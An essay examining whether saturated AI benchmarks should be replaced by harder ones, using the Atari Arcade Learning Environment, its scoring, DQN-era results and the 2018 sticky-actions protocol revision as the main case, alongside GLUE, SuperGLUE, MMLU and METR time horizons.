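# Whether saturated AI benchmarks should be replaced by harder ones, with the Atari evaluation protocol as the main case

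## What saturation means and how the Atari benchmark is scored

In artificial intelligence research, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best systems all score about the same, near the top, and the scores no longer distinguish them. Some want to replace a saturated benchmark with a harder one. Others would correct the test procedure, demand more on the same tasks, or keep the benchmark for other kinds of research. Researchers have proposed all of these responses for the Atari benchmark, a collection of video games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977.

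The choice of benchmark matters because benchmark results guide decisions about which models to deploy and inform policy and regulation (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026, *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*). They also steer research, since people tend to work where they can show progress. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, credit the Atari games with motivating the field to build more generally competent programs. But a benchmark's influence can fade. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, found that once a model family from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google scored highly on a benchmark, its later models tended to be tested on it less or not at all.

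### Saturation, stagnation and headroom

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the top systems' scores are statistically indistinguishable and approaching the benchmark's ceiling. Statistical tests are needed because every benchmark has a limited number of questions, so one system can outscore an equally good one by luck. A benchmark has discriminative power if it can show real differences between systems beyond this noise.

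If the top systems score alike but well below the ceiling, Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation instead. The systems may share a weakness, or the test may be too noisy to show how they differ. Older stagnated benchmarks have begun to separate models again after methods changed, for example when models began to reason step by step or use tools.

Headroom is the gap between the best current score and the highest possible score. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) calls a benchmark "already dead" for lack of headroom if the top model scores 80% on the day of release. This is too strong, since up to 20 points may remain, but the worry is reasonable if models improve quickly.

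The highest attainable score on a benchmark is often unknown. If the answer key contains mistakes, the ceiling is below 100%, and nobody knows exactly how far below until someone checks the key. Akhtar and colleagues therefore use the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling. The best score then matches the estimated ceiling by definition, so requiring it to be near the ceiling rules out very little. They concede that saturation and stagnation are hard to tell apart in practice, and the saturation index they computed for 60 language-model benchmarks can be high even where scores are low.

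Other authors use simpler rules. Deveci and Ataman count a benchmark as saturated once a model reaches 80% accuracy, which models had done on 27 of their 52 benchmarks. Some researchers use human-level performance as the threshold, a definition for which Akhtar and colleagues cite Gupta and colleagues (2025). In robotics, *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the best control program is expected to succeed at least half the time on 90% of the tasks. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) uses the narrower term "accuracy saturation", because a benchmark may still distinguish systems on other measures when their accuracy scores are close together.

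These rules can give different results for the same test. Suppose a test has 10,000 questions, the reference human gets 79% of them right, and the five best systems score 96%, 92%, 88%, 84% and 80%. The test is saturated by the 80% rule, and also by the human-level rule, since all five systems beat the human. Yet it can still rank the five, because luck moves a score on 10,000 questions by less than one percentage point and the systems are four points apart. Akhtar and colleagues allow for much more noise, in this case treating the 10,000 questions as if there were only 100. Even so, the first and fifth systems would have to be within about nine points of each other to count as alike. They are 16 points apart, so the test is not saturated by that definition.

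Now suppose that a quarter of the answer key is wrong, so that a system answering every question correctly would score 75%, and that all five systems score between 74% and 75%. The test is no longer useful for comparing these systems, yet it does not count as saturated under the 80% rule. It does under the definition from Akhtar and colleagues.

Their definition is better for a benchmark meant for comparison. They also object to the human-level rule on practical grounds, because reliable human scores are often missing or different teams have measured them in different ways. This objection applies to Atari, where almost everyone reports scores relative to a human.

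### The Arcade Learning Environment

The Atari games became a benchmark through the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), software that Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues introduced in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012). Three of the paper's four authors were at the University of Alberta, and the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii) lists one of them, Michael Bowling, as principal investigator on its *Arcade Learning Environment* page.

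Bellemare and colleagues wanted to test general competence, the ability of one algorithm to learn many different tasks without being tailored to any of them. Testing on a few problems that researchers have built themselves is a poor way to do this, because the algorithm can end up fitted to those problems and the results don't show how much expert effort it would take to move it to a new one. The team therefore asked for tasks that were varied, interesting enough to resemble situations an agent might face in practice, and made by an independent party.

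Atari games met all three demands. Companies had released more than 500 of them, including shooters, puzzles, sports and adventure games. Professional designers had made them for people to enjoy, and no AI researcher had shaped them, even unconsciously, to suit a favourite method. The console was also simple, with 128 bytes of working memory, and a modern computer could run its games up to a hundred times faster than real time. The first paper reported results on 55 games. Later work has used 49, 57 or 60, so the benchmark differs slightly from paper to paper.

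Programs usually learn these games by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The program, called the agent, tries actions, receives rewards, and gradually comes to favour the actions that bring the most reward over the long run, without being shown the right move. In ALE the reward is the change in the game's score.

The agent sees the screen as frames, each 160 pixels wide and 210 high, which the console draws 60 times a second. It chooses from 18 actions, made up of nine joystick positions, each with or without the fire button. ALE passes the choice to Stella, a program that imitates the console, and returns the new frame and any points. An episode is one playthrough, from the reset to the end of the game or to a time limit. Some games need the limit, such as Tennis, where an agent could play forever by never serving.

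In practice researchers put several layers between the agent and the game:

- **Frame skipping.** The agent chooses an action and the software repeats it for several frames. Bellemare and colleagues used five frames, or 12 decisions a second. Four is now the default.
- **Frame merging.** The console drew some objects only on every other frame and relied on the slow fade of 1970s television screens to hide the flicker. The software combines two successive frames so that nothing vanishes.
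- **Frame stacking.** A single still picture does not show which way a ball is moving, so the agent receives the last four pictures together.

These settings affect the scores. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, varied frame skipping and stacking for one well-known agent and saw large changes in performance. Castro also saw large changes when episodes ended at the loss of a single life instead of the end of the game. Two popular software libraries end episodes this way by default, and two others don't. Such rules make up the evaluation protocol, which Machado and colleagues set out to standardise in a revision published in 2018.

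The protocol also fixes how long an agent may train. Bellemare and colleagues gave each agent 5,000 episodes of practice and then 500 test episodes in which it could no longer learn. Machado and colleagues point out that counting episodes is flawed, because a good player survives longer and so gets more practice from the same number of episodes. Researchers now count frames, and usually allow 200 million per game. At four frames per action, that comes to 50 million decisions, and at 60 frames a second it is about 38 days of continuous play. A 2020 variant allows 100,000 decisions, a little under two hours of play.

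### From game points to a human-normalised score

Points in one game mean nothing in another. A good score in Pong is about 19, while one in Video Pinball runs to tens of thousands. To put the games on one scale, researchers convert each score into a human-normalised score:

human-normalised score = 100 × (agent − random) ÷ (human − random)

Here "random" is the average score of a program that presses buttons at random, and "human" is the score of a reference player. Random play therefore scores 0% and the reference player 100%.

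Take Space Invaders. *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware* (2021) reprints the scores for DQN, the agent that made the benchmark famous. Random play earned 148 points, the human 1,652 and DQN 1,976. DQN therefore beat random play by 1,828 points and the human beat it by 1,504. Dividing the one by the other and multiplying by 100 gives 121.5%. The same sum for other games gives very different results:

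| Game | Random play | Human | DQN | Human-normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 31.8 | 401.2 | 1,327.2% |
| Pong | −20.7 | 9.3 | 18.9 | 132.0% |
| Space Invaders | 148 | 1,652 | 1,976 | 121.5% |
| Seaquest | 68.4 | 20,182 | 5,286 | 25.9% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,367 | 0 | 0.0% |

Scores on this scale can exceed 100%, the human level. In Breakout, DQN's score on the scale was more than ten times the human level, so passing that level doesn't show how much further an agent can improve.

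The comparison with human play also depends on who the human was. The 2012 paper used a beginner who had never played an Atari game, and stated that this was not an accurate human benchmark. That beginner averaged 156 points in Seaquest, while the professional games tester in the table scored 20,182. DQN's 5,286 is far above the beginner's score and about a quarter of the tester's.

A single game can also dominate the mean score across games. DQN scored 2,538.6% in Video Pinball. In a set of 25 games, that one result would keep the mean above 100% even if the agent only matched random play in the other 24.

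### DQN and the remark that "Atari is solved"

Google DeepMind published DQN, short for deep Q-network, in *Nature* in February 2015. DQN is a neural network that takes in the stacked pictures and estimates how much reward will follow each possible action. The agent mostly picks the action with the highest estimate, and training corrects the estimates based on what happens next. DQN stores its past experience and trains on random samples from it, because consecutive moments in a game are too alike to learn from well in sequence. It also reduces every reward to −1, 0 or 1 so that the same settings can work for every game, but as Castro notes, this makes a 1-point gain look the same as a 1,000-point gain.

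Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, reported that DQN beat earlier machine learning methods in 43 of 49 games, using the same network design and settings for every game. DeepMind counted 75% of a professional player's normalised score as human level, and DQN reached that in 29 games. It made no progress in some others, such as Montezuma's Revenge, where it scored zero and where an agent may need hundreds of correct actions before the first reward.

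Over the next five years the failures shrank to a handful of games. By 2019 the strongest agents, MuZero and R2D2, beat the human reference in 51 and 52 of 57 games. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) presented the first agent to beat it in all 57. The agent trains a family of policies, some that explore widely and others that focus on scoring points, and learns during training which to favour in each game. Its developers at DeepMind acknowledged that the human scores might underestimate what people can do. Grace (2020) left out this caveat in *Atari early*, a post for the research group AI Impacts dated 1 April 2020, and judged the result probably enough to settle a forecast about Atari.

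The stronger claim that "Atari is solved" has since become common among researchers. Castro's *In Defense of Atari*, an essay based on a 2024 talk, quotes it along with "Research on the ALE is no longer interesting" and a reviewer's refusal to change a rejection because the paper focused on Atari. Castro rejects all three. A year later, Castro attributed this attitude to the growing difficulty of improving on the best scores, which pushes researchers towards benchmarks where gains are easier to make.

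Hard-won gains could mean saturation or stagnation. The definition from Akhtar and colleagues does not settle which, because their estimate of noise is for accuracy-like scores on a fixed set of questions, which Atari points are not. The 2018 revision of the protocol was a response to the worry that an agent could earn a high score by memorising a sequence of moves, not to a belief that the games had become too easy. In October 2026, *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) still described ALE as the most-used benchmark in reinforcement learning and as "far from being solved", on the grounds that agents with superhuman averages often fail when someone makes a game simpler. People who call Atari solved seldom specify whether they mean that an agent outscores one games tester in every game, which Agent57 did, or that agents have learned to play well enough to cope with a small change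 to a game.

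## The view that a solved benchmark needs a harder successor

Researchers usually respond to a solved benchmark by writing a harder one. For example, when MMLU, a test covering subjects from astronomy to international law, came out in 2020, the best language model scored 43.9%. By 2024 the leading models scored close to 90%, and early the next year MMLU's lead author, Dan Hendrycks, co-authored a harder exam of similar breadth, Humanity's Last Exam. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes this as the natural life cycle of a benchmark, in which scores start near the bottom, climb, and flatten out near the top, and researchers then look for something more difficult.

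Defenders of replacing saturated benchmarks argue that a solved benchmark cannot rank systems, that researchers who keep working on it pursue worthless gains, and that people who rely on its scores cannot see further progress.

### The arguments for replacement

Samuel Bowman and George Dahl wrote in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) that flawed systems scored so highly on the standard language tests that there was "little room for researchers who develop better systems to demonstrate their improvements". The same thing later happened with MMLU. Since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%, and Lee notes that about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, which puts the highest legitimate score near 93%.

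Lee adds that differences within that range could be random noise. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so luck alone probably can't explain them, but luck isn't the only source of noise. Chen's *State of Benchmarks* gives the example of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from Python projects, where a system has to repair the code so that the project's tests pass. Three leading models scored 80.9%, 80.0% and 78.0%. The research group Epoch AI had found that changing the scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, could move a score by 11% to 15%, so ranking the three models by score means very little.

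One argument for a harder successor is that people work on what they can measure. Ruder, in *Challenges and Opportunities in NLP Benchmarking*, repeats the linguist Aravind Joshi's remark that researchers without benchmarks are like "astronomers wanting to see the stars but refusing to build telescopes". Konwinski (2024), in *AI benchmarks should be like unit tests*, compares benchmarks to the small automatic checks that programmers often write before building a feature, which fail until the feature exists. Konwinski wants benchmarks that today's best systems fail, because failure will "focus research and engineering efforts on high-leverage areas of improvement", and wanted them to resemble SWE-bench, the larger set from which SWE-bench Verified comes. In May 2024 the leading system on SWE-bench solved 12.5% of the problems and the runner-up 3.8%.

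On a solved benchmark only marginal gains remain, and many of those are too small to distinguish from noise. Developers tend to move on instead of chasing them, but they don't always adopt a new test of the same skill. Deveci and Ataman found that the three model families they followed adopted no new benchmarks for reading comprehension or common-sense reasoning after 2023, although researchers had published several. So the greater danger may be that developers stop testing a skill once its old benchmark is solved. That is still a reason to want a successor, but only if developers will use it.

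Scores also matter to people who don't build models. AI companies justify releasing a model partly by pointing to dangerous things it cannot yet do. A failed test is evidence for such a claim, but a model that passes every test might be able to do far more than the tests measure. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), by a researcher at the evaluation group METR writing in a personal capacity, gives an example from Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top of the tests the company had used to rule out one level of dangerous capability. Anthropic then relied on a survey of 16 of its own researchers, who said the model could not fully replace an entry-level remote colleague. The METR researcher says outsiders may understandably distrust a company's survey of its own staff.

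This is the hardest of the three arguments to answer without new tasks. A company can choose between two models by trying both, but trying a model for a few days does not show the upper limit of what it can do.

### How much an easy question reveals

Test theory, the statistics of exams, gives the argument about ranking an exact form. Its simplest model, the work of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, assigns each system an ability θ and each question a difficulty b. The probability p of a correct answer is then:

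p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − b))

When ability equals difficulty, p is 50%. As ability pulls ahead, p creeps towards 100%.

The information that one answer gives about the system's ability is p(1 − p). As ability rises, the probability p of a correct answer rises at the rate p(1 − p), and the variance of the answer due to chance is also p(1 − p). Statisticians define information as the square of that rate divided by the variance, which gives p(1 − p).

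A question that the system answers correctly half the time gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 units of information. One that it answers correctly 95% of the time gives 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, less than a fifth as much. Information adds up across questions, so it takes about 526 questions at 95% to match the precision of 100 questions at 50%.

| Chance of a correct answer | Information per question | Questions needed to match 100 at 50% |
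|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 100 |
| 80% | 0.16 | about 156 |
| 90% | 0.09 | about 278 |
| 95% | 0.0475 | about 526 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | about 2,525 |

An improvement in ability that raises a system's score from 50% to 62% on a hard test raises it only from 95% to about 97% on an easy one. Random variation in scores also shrinks on the easy test, but by much less.

An alternative to a harder test is a much longer one. The Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics* recommends enough questions to detect a 1% improvement reliably, which usually means at least a few thousand. This is still possible when models score 95%, but at 99% the number of questions needed becomes impractical for any task that is expensive to run or grade.

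The model doesn't account for guessing or mistakes in the answer key. An average can also mislead. A test with an average score of 95% might consist of 900 questions that every system gets right and 100 that each system gets right half the time. All the information comes from those 100 questions, so they could serve as the harder successor on their own.

METR has run into this problem with its best-known measurement, the time horizon. As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR times human experts on software tasks and then fits a curve giving an AI model's chance of success at each task length. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. The curve has the same S-shape as Rasch's, with task length in place of difficulty, and the data can't determine its upper end unless they include long tasks that the model sometimes fails.

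METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) described an expansion of its test set from 170 tasks to 228, with the number of tasks of eight hours or longer rising from 14 to 31. Its estimates for strong models became noticeably tighter. But METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) called even the larger set nearly saturated. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on more than 80% of it, and METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to about 8 hours or 20.

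In April, *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* predicted that METR would be unable to show that Anthropic's next model, Claude Mythos, was significantly better than Opus 4.6, because the intervals were so wide. In May, METR published its result for an early version of Mythos with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

### From GLUE to SuperGLUE

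The clearest statement of the view comes from 2019, when a group of language researchers replaced GLUE, a benchmark they had released about a year earlier, in 2018. GLUE was a collection of nine English tasks, each of which asked a system to classify a sentence or a pair of sentences, for example by deciding whether one sentence follows from another. It had private test data, an average score across the tasks and a public leaderboard. It was meant to reward systems that had learned something general about language and could use it across tasks.

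GLUE arrived just as researchers began to train large neural networks on huge amounts of raw text before adapting them to particular tasks. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) reports that the strongest system without such training scored 63.7 on GLUE, while OpenAI's GPT scored 72.8 and Google's BERT 80.2. The human estimate was 87.1. By early July 2019 a newer system had reached 88.4, and it beat the human estimate on four of the nine tasks.

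These humans were crowd workers with brief training, not experts, and Wang and colleagues knew that beating them did not amount to understanding English. On GLUE's separate diagnostic set, which specialists wrote to test particular features of language, the models' answers had a correlation of 0.42 with the correct ones, compared with 0.80 for people's. On some features the models did no better than chance. Wang and colleagues therefore saw plenty of room for improvement towards GLUE's goals but judged that its score was "no longer a suitable metric" for tracking it.

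The team put out an open call and received about 30 proposals for new tasks. A task had to be beyond the best systems of the time but solvable by most college-educated English speakers, which excluded specialist material such as medical notes. It also needed a reliable automatic score, existing public training data and a suitable licence. The team then tested BERT and a group of human workers on each remaining task, and dropped any that were too hard for untrained people or too easy for BERT.

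Eight tasks remained, including the two hardest from GLUE. In one new task, a system reads that somebody's body cast a shadow over the grass and must choose whether the more likely cause is that the sun was rising or that somebody had cut the grass. Other new tasks involved answering questions about whole paragraphs, a format GLUE had lacked.

At launch, the best version of BERT averaged 71.5, while people averaged 89.8. The widest gap, about 35 points, was on a task that involved working out whom a pronoun refers to, where people made no mistakes. Wang and colleagues believed the gaps would be "challenging to close" and that significant progress would need substantive innovations in several core areas of machine learning.

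Progress came faster than that. Google's T5 scored 88.9 in October 2019, five months after SuperGLUE's release, and Microsoft's DeBERTa passed the human estimate in January 2021 with 90.3. Both belonged to the same broad family as BERT, but they had refinements and, above all, were much larger. Ruder mentions that the Stanford AI Index, an annual survey of the field, still used SuperGLUE in its 2021 edition as a proxy for overall progress in language processing. Wei later wrote in *Successful language model evals* that GLUE and SuperGLUE had both saturated too quickly to show big gains, and that people stopped using them.

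SuperGLUE measured difficulty as the gap between human and BERT scores. That gap was real in 2019 but could not predict how hard the tasks would be for the next model. Choosing harder tasks also did not solve the problem the diagnostic set had exposed, that a system could match people on the average score while missing basic features of the language. A defender can answer that SuperGLUE did its job, since it ranked systems for most of two years when GLUE no longer could.

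### The launch-accuracy rule

Builders of later benchmarks concluded that new ones should be much harder. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* recommends that the best models start at 0.1% to 10% accuracy on a new benchmark. The rule comes from a 2024 essay by Ofir Press, a co-creator of SWE-bench. Chen quotes a more extreme version from the same essay, in which Press asks for benchmarks where systems would score "-200% at launch", with questions "so hard that even if the models improve 3x they'll still get zero".

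Building a benchmark and getting it adopted takes months, and models improve in the meantime, so it should be hard enough to test the models that will exist by then.

The rule doesn't follow directly from the information formula, which is symmetrical. A question that a system gets right 5% of the time is exactly as uninformative as one it gets right 95% of the time. Measuring ability equally well would take about 250 times as many questions at a 0.1% success rate as at 50%. On a 500-question test, a score of 0.1% is half a question. If every system scores zero, the benchmark can't rank them, just as it couldn't if they all scored 100%.

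Press's rule keeps a benchmark useful for longer. A benchmark is most informative while scores pass through the middle of the range, and one that launches at 5% still has that period ahead of it, while one that launches at 80% is already past it. The rule therefore gives up some ability to compare today's systems in order to compare later ones better, which is a reasonable trade if progress is quick and the questions are sound.

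### Hard for the wrong reasons

Every model may fail a question that is obscure, badly worded or wrongly marked. This is a serious problem for a harder benchmark, because selecting for difficulty raises the share of such questions. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 questions in a pool have a wrong answer in the key, and a model solves 90% of the sound questions and none of the faulty ones. It fails 95 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones. If the benchmark's builder keeps only those 145 questions, the faulty share rises from 5% to 34%.

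Something similar happened with SWE-bench Verified, even though human reviewers had already screened it. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each problem. They found that 82 of the problems (59.4%) had material faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible for anyone to solve. In about a third of the 138, the tests required details of one solution and rejected others that worked. The 82 faulty problems make up 16% of the benchmark, so they accounted for some of the apparent room for improvement.

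Filtering out solved questions also distorts later scores. In *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, the blogger shash42 imagines a builder who tests a leading model on a pool of questions, throws away the 70% it gets right and launches with the rest. The model scores 0% at launch, so the builder can announce that AI is unable to do the task. But if luck alone decided which questions the model missed, the next model would score 70% without being any better. Real failures aren't pure luck, as shash42 admits, but any luck in them makes later progress look larger than it is. SuperGLUE was less exposed to this problem because its team dropped whole tasks rather than single questions.

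Bowman, who had helped build both GLUE and SuperGLUE, later shared part of this worry. Two years after SuperGLUE, he and Dahl criticised the trend towards adversarial test sets, which are made of examples chosen because current models get them wrong. Such a set guarantees low scores, but they argued that it obscures the abilities the benchmark is supposed to measure. They still wanted benchmarks that left more room for improvement, as long as the difficulty didn't come from collecting the mistakes of one generation of models.

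### How benchmark builders reply

Builders of hard benchmarks mostly accept these objections but answer that careful work can meet them. Bercovich, in *What Makes a Good Terminal Bench Task*, tells task writers to run each task themselves and read the records of failed attempts, because a failure should reveal something about the model, not an unfair task. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* advises builders to suspect the task first when a system fails it in all of many trials. Even shash42 points out that Press's essay warned about unintended shortcuts, in an often overlooked section of further guidelines.

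People can also show that a question is solvable. When ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, launched in 2025, language models on their own scored 0%. But at least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts, according to a statement by Greg Kamradt, one of its organisers, reproduced in Willison (2025). A zero on such a test shows a real difference between people and machines, but it doesn't rank the machines against one another.

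Models that all score zero on a new benchmark may not stay there for long. ProgramBench, which asks models to build large applications, launched with every leading model at 0%, and a GPT model scored above zero about a week later, according to Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks John Yang ProgramBench*. The benchmark began to separate systems almost at once, but it may not have been as far beyond the models as its authors thought.

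In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Greg Burnham, who leads the group's benchmarking, goes further and argues that even a benchmark already saturated on release is useful, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a definite result. Burnham also advises releasing a small sample of the hardest questions first to see whether models solve them before building the rest. This costs less than finding out after the whole benchmark is built, and it would also catch some of the faulty questions.

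Given the information formula, a better answer is to spread the difficulty widely, so that every system meets some questions near its own level. Burnham's colleague Tom Adamczewski has tried this with MirrorCode. The AI receives a program's documentation and a working copy to run, but not the source code, and must write a program that behaves identically. The setup works for a program of ten lines or, in principle, ten million. In the spring of 2026, the early, smaller tasks were already saturated. AI systems could rebuild a program of about 16,000 lines but had yet to finish the hardest tasks, which involved programs of around 100,000 lines. The scores show how far each system gets, and the builder can add larger programs without changing the rules.

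Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) suggests using tasks that have no perfect score, such as making a program run faster, so that a benchmark doesn't saturate when AI passes the human level. Another option is to pose unsolved mathematical problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check. These problems have no answer key, which also removes the worry about errors in it.

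In many Atari games, points keep accumulating for as long as the agent survives, which is why human-normalised scores can run to thousands of percent. Pong is an exception, since the best possible result is 21–0. The arguments about ranking and hidden progress apply less to Atari than to a test like MMLU, because most Atari games have no maximum score for the best agents to cluster near. The case for a harder replacement therefore has to rest mainly on the claim that additional points in these games are no longer worth the research effort. Whether they are depends on what an agent has to learn to earn them.

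## The view that the test procedure should be corrected first, as Atari's was in 2018

In the original version of ALE, a high score was poor evidence that an agent had learned to play, because it might only be repeating a memorised sequence of moves. Harder games would not fix this, because an agent could memorise winning sequences for some of them too. So before anyone calls the games solved or builds new ones, it makes sense to check that a high score requires the skill researchers want to measure.

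Machado and colleagues kept the Atari games and changed the rules of the test in what they called a "check-up" of ALE.

### Why the old scores were hard to compare

By then researchers had used ALE in hundreds of papers, but they had run the games under different rules. Bellemare and colleagues had ended an episode when the game was over, while DQN's developers ended a training episode whenever the agent lost a life. The DQN rule can teach an agent to avoid dying, though Bellemare later found that it can also lower scores.

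Researchers also differed in how they tuned settings such as the size of each learning step. Bellemare and colleagues had tuned on five games and tested on the others, to see how well a method worked on games it had not been tuned for. Some later researchers tuned on the whole set, and others tuned separately for each game. The amount of training could also be unclear, because researchers did not always state whether they counted the frames an agent skipped. At four frames per action, counting them makes the figure four times as large.

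The largest differences came from the choice of which score to report. DQN's developers tested the agent regularly during training and reported the score of the best version. Machado and colleagues show what this can hide by comparing DQN on the game Centipede with an older kind of agent, Sarsa(λ) with Blob-PROST features. Sarsa(λ) estimates the value of each action as a weighted sum of features of the screen. Blob-PROST is a hand-designed list of such features, describing which coloured blobs are on the screen and how far apart they are.

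After 100 million frames the Sarsa agent averaged 15,600 points in Centipede. After 200 million it averaged 1,189, because its learning had become unstable and it had lost its good strategy. DQN never averaged more than about 3,100 at any of the four points where the team measured it, but it finished at 2,839. The Sarsa agent's best result is therefore about five times DQN's, while its final result is less than half of DQN's. The best of many noisy measurements is also partly due to luck, so reporting it overstates every agent's performance.

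### The Brute

The Atari 2600 had no source of random numbers, and ALE started every game in exactly the same state. The same sequence of moves therefore led to the same result every time. Some of the 2018 paper's authors had built a program to exploit this, called the Brute, and had described it briefly in 2015. It works as follows:

1. The Brute records every action it takes in an episode and every screen that follows. It stores these records as a branching tree that starts at the reset.
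2. When the episode ends, it works backwards from the last move to the first. At each point it notes the highest total of points that any known continuation has reached.
3. In the next episode it follows the moves with the highest totals, with an occasional random move. If the random move leads to a higher total, the new branch becomes the path to follow.
4. The more often it has visited a point in the tree, the less often it tries something random there. It therefore settles on its opening moves and does most of its searching further along.

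Suppose in the first episode the Brute moves left, fires, moves right and ends with 10 points. In the second it moves left again, happens to wait instead of firing, and ends with 30. The value of moving left at the start rises from 10 to 30, and the third episode begins with left and wait. A normal learning agent would have to try a move many times to find its average result, but the Brute needs only one try because the result never varies.

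The Brute stores screens only to check which branch it is on. It does not interpret them, and it cannot apply what it learns in one situation to another that looks similar. This crude method still does well because single button presses rarely matter much in these games, so following one promising path and varying it a little is more efficient than exploring everything.

In 2015, under an earlier protocol, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games. For the 2018 paper, Machado and colleagues ran it for 50 million frames on the five games that Bellemare and colleagues had used for tuning, and compared it with DQN and the Sarsa agent. The Brute scored about twice as high as either in Space Invaders and also won in Asterix. It lost in the other three games, including Freeway, where it scored 1.1 and both rivals scored 32. So memorising did not work well in every game,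 but in some it was enough to beat agents that had learned to respond to the screen. Researchers call the Brute's way of playing open-loop, because nothing on the screen affects the next move, and play that responds to the screen closed-loop.

### Sticky actions

To separate the two kinds of play, Machado and colleagues added a little randomness to the controls, which they called sticky actions. In every frame there is a fixed probability, written ς, that the game ignores the agent's choice and repeats the action it executed in the frame before:

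executed action = the agent's choice, with probability 1 − ς
executed action = the previous executed action, with probability ς

They set ς to 0.25. Suppose an agent has been moving left and now decides to move right, and that each of its decisions lasts four frames. One possible course of events is:

| Frame | Agent's choice | Random draw | Executed action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | repeat | left |
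| 2 | right | repeat | left |
| 3 | right | obey | right |
| 4 | right | repeat | right |
| 5 | stand still | obey | stand still |

The move to the right begins two frames late. In frame 4 the draw is "repeat" again, but this changes nothing because the previous action was already a move to the right. Sticky actions therefore delay a change of action but never introduce a move the agent did not choose.

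The probability of a delay of k frames is ς^k × (1 − ς). The paper prints this formula with ς and 1 − ς swapped, which would give a new action only a 25% chance of taking effect immediately. With ς at 0.25, a new action starts immediately 75% of the time, one frame late about 19% of the time and two frames late about 5% of the time. The average delay is a third of a frame, or about 6 milliseconds. According to the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*, part of ALE's current documentation, 0.25 was the highest value at which human testers could not detect lag.

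Such small delays are enough to defeat a memorised sequence. If the sequence contains 20 changes of action, all of them happen on time only about once in 300 attempts. With 100 changes, the chance is about one in three trillion. The Brute then keeps reaching points it has never seen, where its tree has no actions to follow.

Machado and colleagues had three requirements for the design. The executed action should depend only on the agent's current choice and the last executed action, so that the game carries as little hidden information as possible from one frame to the next. The change should be easy to make in ALE, without modifying the Stella emulator. And the games should not become more difficult, meaning that an agent that did not rely on determinism should score as well as before. This last requirement separates this kind of correction from a harder benchmark, because the team wanted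 to lower the Brute's score without changing the scores of the other agents.

They then ran the five games again with sticky actions. Each cell gives the average score without them, followed by the score with them:

| Game | The Brute | Sarsa with Blob-PROST | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 → 308 | 4,173 → 3,411 | 3,501 → 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 → 428 | 2,098 → 1,851 | 4,687 → 4,552 |
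| Freeway | 1.1 → 0.0 | 32.1 → 31.8 | 32.2 → 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 → 81 | 1,340 → 1,204 | 1,397 → 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 → 148 | 723 → 583 | 673 → 687 |

The Brute lost 96% of its score in Asterix. In Space Invaders it fell to 148 points, the same score DQN's developers had recorded for random play. DQN's scores barely changed, except for an 11% drop in Asterix that could be due to chance, since it was trained only five times per game.

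It is less clear whether the difficulty stayed the same. Machado and colleagues concluded that only the Brute did substantially worse, but the Sarsa agent lost 18% of its score in Asterix and 19% in Space Invaders. Those are averages over 24 runs, which varied too little for luck to explain the losses. Either the games had become slightly harder or the Sarsa agent had been benefiting a little from the fixed timing, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two. Castro also notes that sticky actions can affect a game's difficulty. The design requirement therefore seems to have held only approximately for learning agents.

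### The alternatives they rejected

Other researchers had already tried to discourage memorising. The most common method, from DQN's developers, was to start each episode with no-ops (commands to do nothing) for a random number of frames, up to 30. This defeats a single memorised sequence, but the game remains deterministic afterwards and has at most 31 possible starts, so a program like the Brute can learn a separate sequence for each. In Freeway the waiting has no effect.

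| Method | How it works | Main objections |
|---|---|---|
| Random no-ops | The agent waits for a random number of frames at the start | The rest of the game stays deterministic |
| Human starts | The agent starts from a random point in a person's game | The rest of the game stays deterministic, and the choice of points can introduce bias |
| Random action noise | The game sometimes replaces the agent's action with a random one | One random move can ruin a careful plan |
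| Random frame skips | Each action lasts for a random number of frames | The agent cannot react while an action lasts, yet its actions always start instantly |

Human starts also make scores hard to compare, because an agent that can win a full game of Pong by 21 points can't do so if it starts late in the match. The trouble with random action noise is clearest in Q\*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid of cubes and loses a life by hopping off the edge. A random action can cause that hop. With sticky actions, the agent can let go of the joystick before it reaches the edge, and the old move will probably stop in time.

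Machado and colleagues also considered letting the game run in real time without waiting for the agent, as some other test environments do. Results would then depend on the computer's speed, and the game would become deterministic again on a fast enough machine.

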